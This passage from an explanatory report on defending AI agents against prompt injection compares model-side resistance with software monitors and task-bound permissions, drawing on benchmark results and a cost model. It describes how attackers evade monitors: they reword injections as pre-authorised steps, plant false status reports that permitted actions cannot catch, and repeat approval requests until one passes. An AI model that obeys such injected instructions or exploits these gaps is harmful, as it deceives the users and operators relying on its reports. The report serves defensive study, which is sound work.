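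They also describe a coding agent that has to investigate a bug report, which says that reproducing the bug requires downloading and running a script. This is a normal request, and human developers sometimes run such scripts without checking them. Knowing who filed the report wouldn't show whether the script steals passwords, and reading the code might not either. It may be better to run the script on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network access than to rely on anyone's judgement of it. The agent can often still find out whether the bug is real, and a malicious script has nothing to steal.

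## What model resistance adds once enforcement is in place

A company that runs an agent will usually have both a model with some resistance to prompt injection and software that limits what the model can do. The value of that resistance then depends on which attacks the software lets through and how much damage they can do.

### Expected harm, one class of attack at a time

Suppose a company sorts the attacks it faces into classes, such as "copy a file to an outsider" and "put a false account number in a report". For class *i*, let *n*ᵢ be the number of attempts in a year and *s*ᵢ the average loss when one succeeds. As before, *f*ᵢ is the share of attempts in which the model obeys, and *g*ᵢ is the share of the resulting actions that the monitor lets through. The expected harm per year is

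*H* = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

where Σ adds up the classes. Similar products appear elsewhere in work on risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. It reduces the severity by the chance that somebody detects the damage in time and repairs it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) combines the likelihood of each threat with its impact and the exposure left after controls. For the false account number, *s* would include the chance that Daniel acts on it.

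If better training lowers *f*ᵢ by Δ, expected harm falls by *n*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ × Δ. This reduction ranges from zero when the monitor admits nothing (*g*ᵢ = 0) to as much as training would achieve with no monitor when it admits everything (*g*ᵢ = 1).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make 100 attempts a year on Maya's company and the model obeys 10% of them. Ninety attempts aim to steal a price list, and each theft would cost £10,000. The other ten aim to plant a false account number, which costs £2,000 on average because Daniel often checks. The monitor blocks every theft but none of the false numbers.

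| Situation | Expected loss per year | Saved by halving *f* |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | £92,000 | £46,000 |
| Monitor, same attacks | £2,000 | £1,000 |
| Monitor, all attackers switch to false numbers | £20,000 | £10,000 |

With the monitor in place, better training looks almost worthless until attackers respond. After they switch to actions the monitor permits, training is worth ten times as much, though still much less than it was without a monitor. That last result assumes that a false account number costs the company only £2,000. If it cost as much as a stolen list, the expected loss after the switch would be £100,000, and halving *f* would save £50,000, more than it did before the company had a monitor. Enforcement therefore reduces the value of resistance only if some attackers can't switch, or if the permitted actions they switch to do less harm. A competitor who wants the price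 list can't switch, because a false account number is no use to them, but a fraudster who wants money can.

Model resistance adds little when *g* is close to zero, as the results for ROPE show. Ma and colleagues ran four models on AgentDyn, and without a defence the attack success rate ranged from 37.4% for GPT-4o to 61.8% for Qwen3-235B. With ROPE, it was 0.2% or 0.3% for every model, so choosing the most resistant one would have made almost no difference. With Progent, a looser system, the rate still ranged from 1.7% for GPT-4o to 17.1% for Qwen3-235B. ROPE's rates are so uniform partly because the benchmark contains few attacks of a kind that ROPE can't block.

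*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, gives an example of the opposite case. One defence was a fixed list that blocked the tool for changing network settings but let the agent read sensitive details of the network's layout. Attacks aimed at those details led to an unsafe action in 100% of cases, the same as with no defence. The models' own resistance would have mattered as much here as it does without enforcement, but they had little of it. Telling them to be careful, without any list, only lowered the rate to 91.67%.

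The same text sometimes has to work on both the model and the enforcement layer, which can make an attack harder. Narisetty and colleagues attacked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, protected by Progent, which uses a language model to update its policy as the agent works. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. To get past the policy model, the researchers then rewrote the injection to present the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. The success rate fell further, to 2.6%, probably because the milder wording was also less effective on the agent. They tried only one handwritten template, and they didn't test attacks that stay within permitted actions, where the attacker doesn't have to get past a policy model and can use whatever wording works best on the agent.

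### A test with two small models

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) provides the most direct test of how the layers combine. The test used 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools. Five tools only read, and the other seven act, for example by sending email, running commands or changing the target value of a machine's controller. A separate program judged each attack by whether the agent did anything the user's request did not authorise.

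They built four monitors of increasing strictness:

- The *allow-list* checks only the name of the tool.
- The *basic argument checks* also examine the inputs.
- The *hardened argument checks* catch disguised inputs, such as an extra recipient hidden in a list or a file path that leads out of the permitted folder.
- The *task-bound monitor* gives the agent only the permissions that the current task needs, and restricts sending data out after it has read something confidential.

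The researchers checked how many of 33 working attack variants each monitor would admit, with no model involved. The allow-list admitted 27, the basic checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1.

They then ran the tasks with two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each defence on each model with 156 attacks and 78 ordinary runs. The model-side defences were a warning in the prompt, spotlighting, and a detector, which was the same model asked to classify the incoming text.

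| Defence | 1.5B: model proposed the attack | 1.5B: attack succeeded | 7B: model proposed the attack | 7B: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Basic argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
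| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitors had little effect on what the models tried to do. Behind the task-bound monitor, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded. The hardened checks had let through far fewer of the 33 variants than the basic ones, but here the two did about equally well because the models made no systematic attempt to disguise their inputs. In the researchers' simulation of a persistent attacker who did vary the inputs, 84.6% of attacks got past the basic checks and 30.8% got past the hardened ones.

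The task-bound monitor did so well partly because the researchers built it to permit the same actions that the judging program counts as authorised, so for most tasks it could hardly make a mistake. A company would have to work out those permissions itself and would probably leave some gaps.

### The status report that got through

All the attacks that got past the task-bound monitor came from one task. The agent was supposed to write a status report, and the attacker wanted it to report falsely that the pressure was normal. The monitor allowed the agent to write the report and had no way to check whether the contents were true.

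If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task had 12. The larger model's 7.7% is 12 of the 156, so the attack on the status report succeeded every time. The study's figures for repeated attempts agree with this. The average attack success rate against the larger model is 8% after one attempt and still 8% after ten, as it would be if attacks always succeeded on one task and never on the other 12. The smaller model's 1.3% is two of the 156 attacks, or two of the 12 on the status report.

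The average of 7.7% is therefore misleading for anyone using an agent to write status reports, because the figure for that job is 100% and the monitor did not lower it. Aljumaily and colleagues make the related point that the monitor determines which attacks can succeed but not how often they do.

The larger model probably did worse because it was better at following instructions in general, including the attacker's. The scoring also missed some attacks, because it counted a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, one of them marked as an attack a report that the program had missed because it called the pressure normal in different words. The smaller model also gave empty or unreadable output in 13% of its attack episodes.

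Adding spotlighting and the detector to the task-bound monitor reduced successful attacks to zero out of 156 for both models. Only 12 of those attempts targeted the status report, so the true success rate on that task could still be as high as about 24%. The detector is also a classifier, so the result may not be a good guide to what better training would achieve. But it does show that a model-based check can stop an attack that the monitor has to allow.

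With the larger model, the detector and spotlighting also stopped every attack without a monitor, so the monitor was not needed in these tests. But the tests used a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker could revise them to evade the detector. Rewording an attack would not make the task-bound monitor permit an email to a stranger.

The larger model completed all 78 ordinary runs with the extra layers in place. The smaller model completed 44% with them and 71% with the task-bound monitor alone. It completed 50% with no defence and 37% with the detector but no monitor. The monitor helped because, without defences, the smaller model broke the rules in 40% of ordinary runs even without an attacker, and the monitor blocked those actions too.

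### Why the worst case stayed at 23.1%

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated attackers that they could not test on real models. The tools, monitors and scoring were working code, but a formula decided how likely the model was to obey:

P(obey) = σ(*a* + *u* + *b* × *k* − *δ*)

Here *a* is how vulnerable the model is to attacks in general, *u* adjusts for the task, *k* is the strength of the attack, *b* sets how much that strength matters, and *δ* is the protection from model-side defences. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

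Raising *a* from −4 to 4 increased the success rate of a single attack from 2.2% to 98.2% against a model with only a warning in its prompt, and from 0.5% to 7.7% behind the task-bound monitor. The model's resistance still mattered behind the monitor, but only for one task in 13.

The simulation's worst case assumes a fully compromised model, which obeys every planted instruction and tries every attack in the attacker's library. In this case, attacks got past the task-bound monitor in 23.1% of episodes, or three tasks out of 13. Adding spotlighting and the detector did not change this rate.

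The simulation differs from the real models, for which the same additions reduced the rate to zero, because it assumes that *f* is 1 for a compromised model, whatever defences surround it. Its success rate therefore depends only on *g*, and the 23.1% is the most an attacker can achieve. Model-side defences can greatly lower the average success rate over particular attacks without changing that maximum, and they happened to stop all the attacks tried on the real models.

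A company deciding whether to let an agent control machinery should probably care most about the worst harm the agent could do. With the task-bound monitor in place, even the compromised model took no action that the researchers rated 8 or more out of 10 for severity. Model-side defences still matter to a company estimating its yearly losses from fraud, because that estimate depends on the average harm.

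The simulation also includes a less extreme attacker, who makes up to 25 attempts and learns from failures. This attacker's success rate behind the monitor was 8% with or without the model-side defences. This result is less reliable, because the researchers assumed that repeated attempts wear those defences down, and their own data partly contradict this. After ten attempts with the best of the fixed attacks, the larger model's detector had still stopped every attack, while the smaller model's had let 38% through. The warning in the prompt, however, failed under repetition, with attack success rates of 85% and 91%.

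The formula itself also did badly in tests on the 1.5B model, where the wording of an attack mattered far more than its rated strength. A planted instruction saying that the document's owner required an action worked 50% of the time, while one styled as an urgent system notice, which was rated as stronger, worked only 4% of the time.

The severity ratings are also assumptions, and each tool has a fixed rating regardless of how the agent uses it. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5 and changing a machine's target value 9. The average harm from the compromised model behind the task-bound monitor was 0.69 out of 10, which is what three attacks rated 3 would give over 13 tasks. But a file that falsely reports normal pressure may lead an engineer to leave a dangerous machine running. If those three attacks scored 9, the average would be about 2.1.

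Resistance also helps when the policy has gaps. When the researchers removed a random fifth of the policy's rules, the compromised model's average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and removing two fifths raised it to 3.21. Until somebody notices, an attack through such a gap has a *g* of 1, and the company depends on its model and its approvers to stop it.

### Limiting the number of approval requests

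The simulation adds a human approver who catches 90% of harmful requests when fresh and fewer as requests accumulate. Requiring approval only for actions rated 8 or more made no difference behind the task-bound monitor, which had already blocked all the harmful ones. Also requiring approval for lower-rated actions once the agent had read untrusted text cut the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%. This policy produced slightly more than one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

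With no monitor at all, approval failed completely, because a compromised model can keep asking until a harmful request gets through. A fixed limit on requests, after which the software refuses the rest automatically, helps with this:

| Requests allowed per episode | Severe actions, approval only | Average harm, approval only | Average harm, approval and task-bound monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 0.04 |
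| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 0.24 |
| No limit | 100% | 10.00 | 0.24 |

A limit of one request reduced completion of ordinary tasks by about four percentage points without a monitor and by half a point with one. That seems a good trade, but the 90% assumed for the simulated approver is very generous. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused an obviously dangerous command. The simulated approver also spots false status reports as well as it spots dangerous commands, whereas a real person could spot a false report only by checking the pressure.

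### Whether the two layers fail on the same attacks

People often justify layered defences by multiplying the layers' failure rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this is valid only if the layers fail independently.

In the tests on the Qwen models, multiplying the monitor's failure rate by the model's did not accurately predict how often attacks succeeded. The task-bound monitor admitted attacks on one task in 13, or 7.7%. Multiplying this by how often each model followed injected instructions predicts a success rate of 6.5% for the larger model and 4.9% for the smaller one. The actual rates were 7.7% and 1.3%, because on the one task where the monitor admitted attacks, the larger model was at its least resistant and the smaller model was unusually resistant. This difference comes from a single task and could easily be chance, but it shows why overall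 rates are a poor substitute for rates by class of attack.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlap on a larger scale, using 560 agent actions that a defence should block. One defence was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges each missed 10.5%, so 1.1% would get past both if their failures were independent, but 5.2% did. Using a judge from a different company didn't help much.

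The study also shows that a layer can improve without making the whole system safer. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth. But when the rules ran alongside three judges, the new rules caught nothing extra, because the judges already caught those actions.

Yang tested checks on proposed actions, not the resistance of the agent's own model, so the results apply here by analogy. They suggest that a resistant model's failures will overlap less with a rule-based monitor's than with those of a second model acting as approver. But Yang says the data don't establish that even the rules and judges fail independently, and the failures of those two overlapped considerably more on a set of risky commands from another research team.

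No attacker was adapting to the defences in Yang's study either, and one who does adapt can look for attacks that both layers miss. Suppose half of all attacks instruct the model to steal and half instruct it to make false statements. The model obeys 90% of the theft instructions, but the monitor blocks every theft. The model obeys only 10% of the instructions to make false statements, but the monitor allows them all. Overall, 5% of attacks succeed, because each layer is strong where the other is weak. Multiplying the model's average rate of obeying (50%) by the monitor's average rate of allowing (50%) would wrongly give 25%. If the attackers give up on theft, the success rate doubles from 5% to 10%, although neither layer has changed.

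### Three ways to divide the work

Aljumaily and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted component. In their view, the monitor provides the guarantee, and model-side defences are "noise reduction" that lowers the number of attempted violations. The evidence for this position is strongest where software can check the inputs to harmful actions, as it could for most of those in the ROPE tests.

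It also draws support from the poor record of model-side defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others, who revised attacks against 12 published defences. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including 96% against a later version of Meta's SecAlign. Nobody has tested monitors as hard, so monitors may look better partly because the attacks on them were weaker.

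*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how well the two kinds of defence protect secrets. A fixed filter on the model's output prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. Repeating the rules after the untrusted text (called sandwiching) let through 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds but 3.8% over 277. The test favours enforcement, because a secret known in advance is about the easiest thing for a filter to recognise. Even so, a combination of model-side defences without the filter limited the worst leak to a severity of 0.10, while each one alone had allowed leaks of 0.9 or more. Model-side defences may therefore reduce the damage from an attack even though they can't guarantee protection.

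OpenAI combines training with limits on what the agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service employee who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious messages, but it also relies on the employee to turn down bad claims. The cap doesn't stop false claims for smaller amounts, so the employee's judgement is the main protection against those.

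The best evidence for this position is OpenAI's report that safety training stops most of the attacks the company knows of. The report concerns a widely used product but gives no rates. The Trajectory Labs test also supports the position, since the Claude models did better without an approver than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, argues that defences at different stages can't replace one another. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes model defences as protecting the agent's reasoning, and system defences as protecting the boundary between the agent and its tools. Both papers base their arguments on how the defences work, not on measurements of what each adds.

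Xiang and colleagues propose designing the layers together, using rules wherever they are enough and training the model for the narrow decisions that remain. If this worked, training could focus on the classes of attack where *g* is high, since the formula implies it is most valuable there. Yang found that rules and models miss different actions, which is encouraging for this approach, but nobody has tested a complete system of this kind against determined attackers.

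Xiang and colleagues also point out that training a model simply to ignore planted instructions has a weakness, because the rest of a document that contains an attack may be unsafe too. Suppose the message with Northgate's false bank details also tells the assistant to forward the price list. A well-trained model would ignore the command, but it would still summarize the message and copy the attacker's account number into Daniel's report. Xiang and colleagues propose tracing instructions to their source, which could let software leave the whole message out of the report and tell Maya why.
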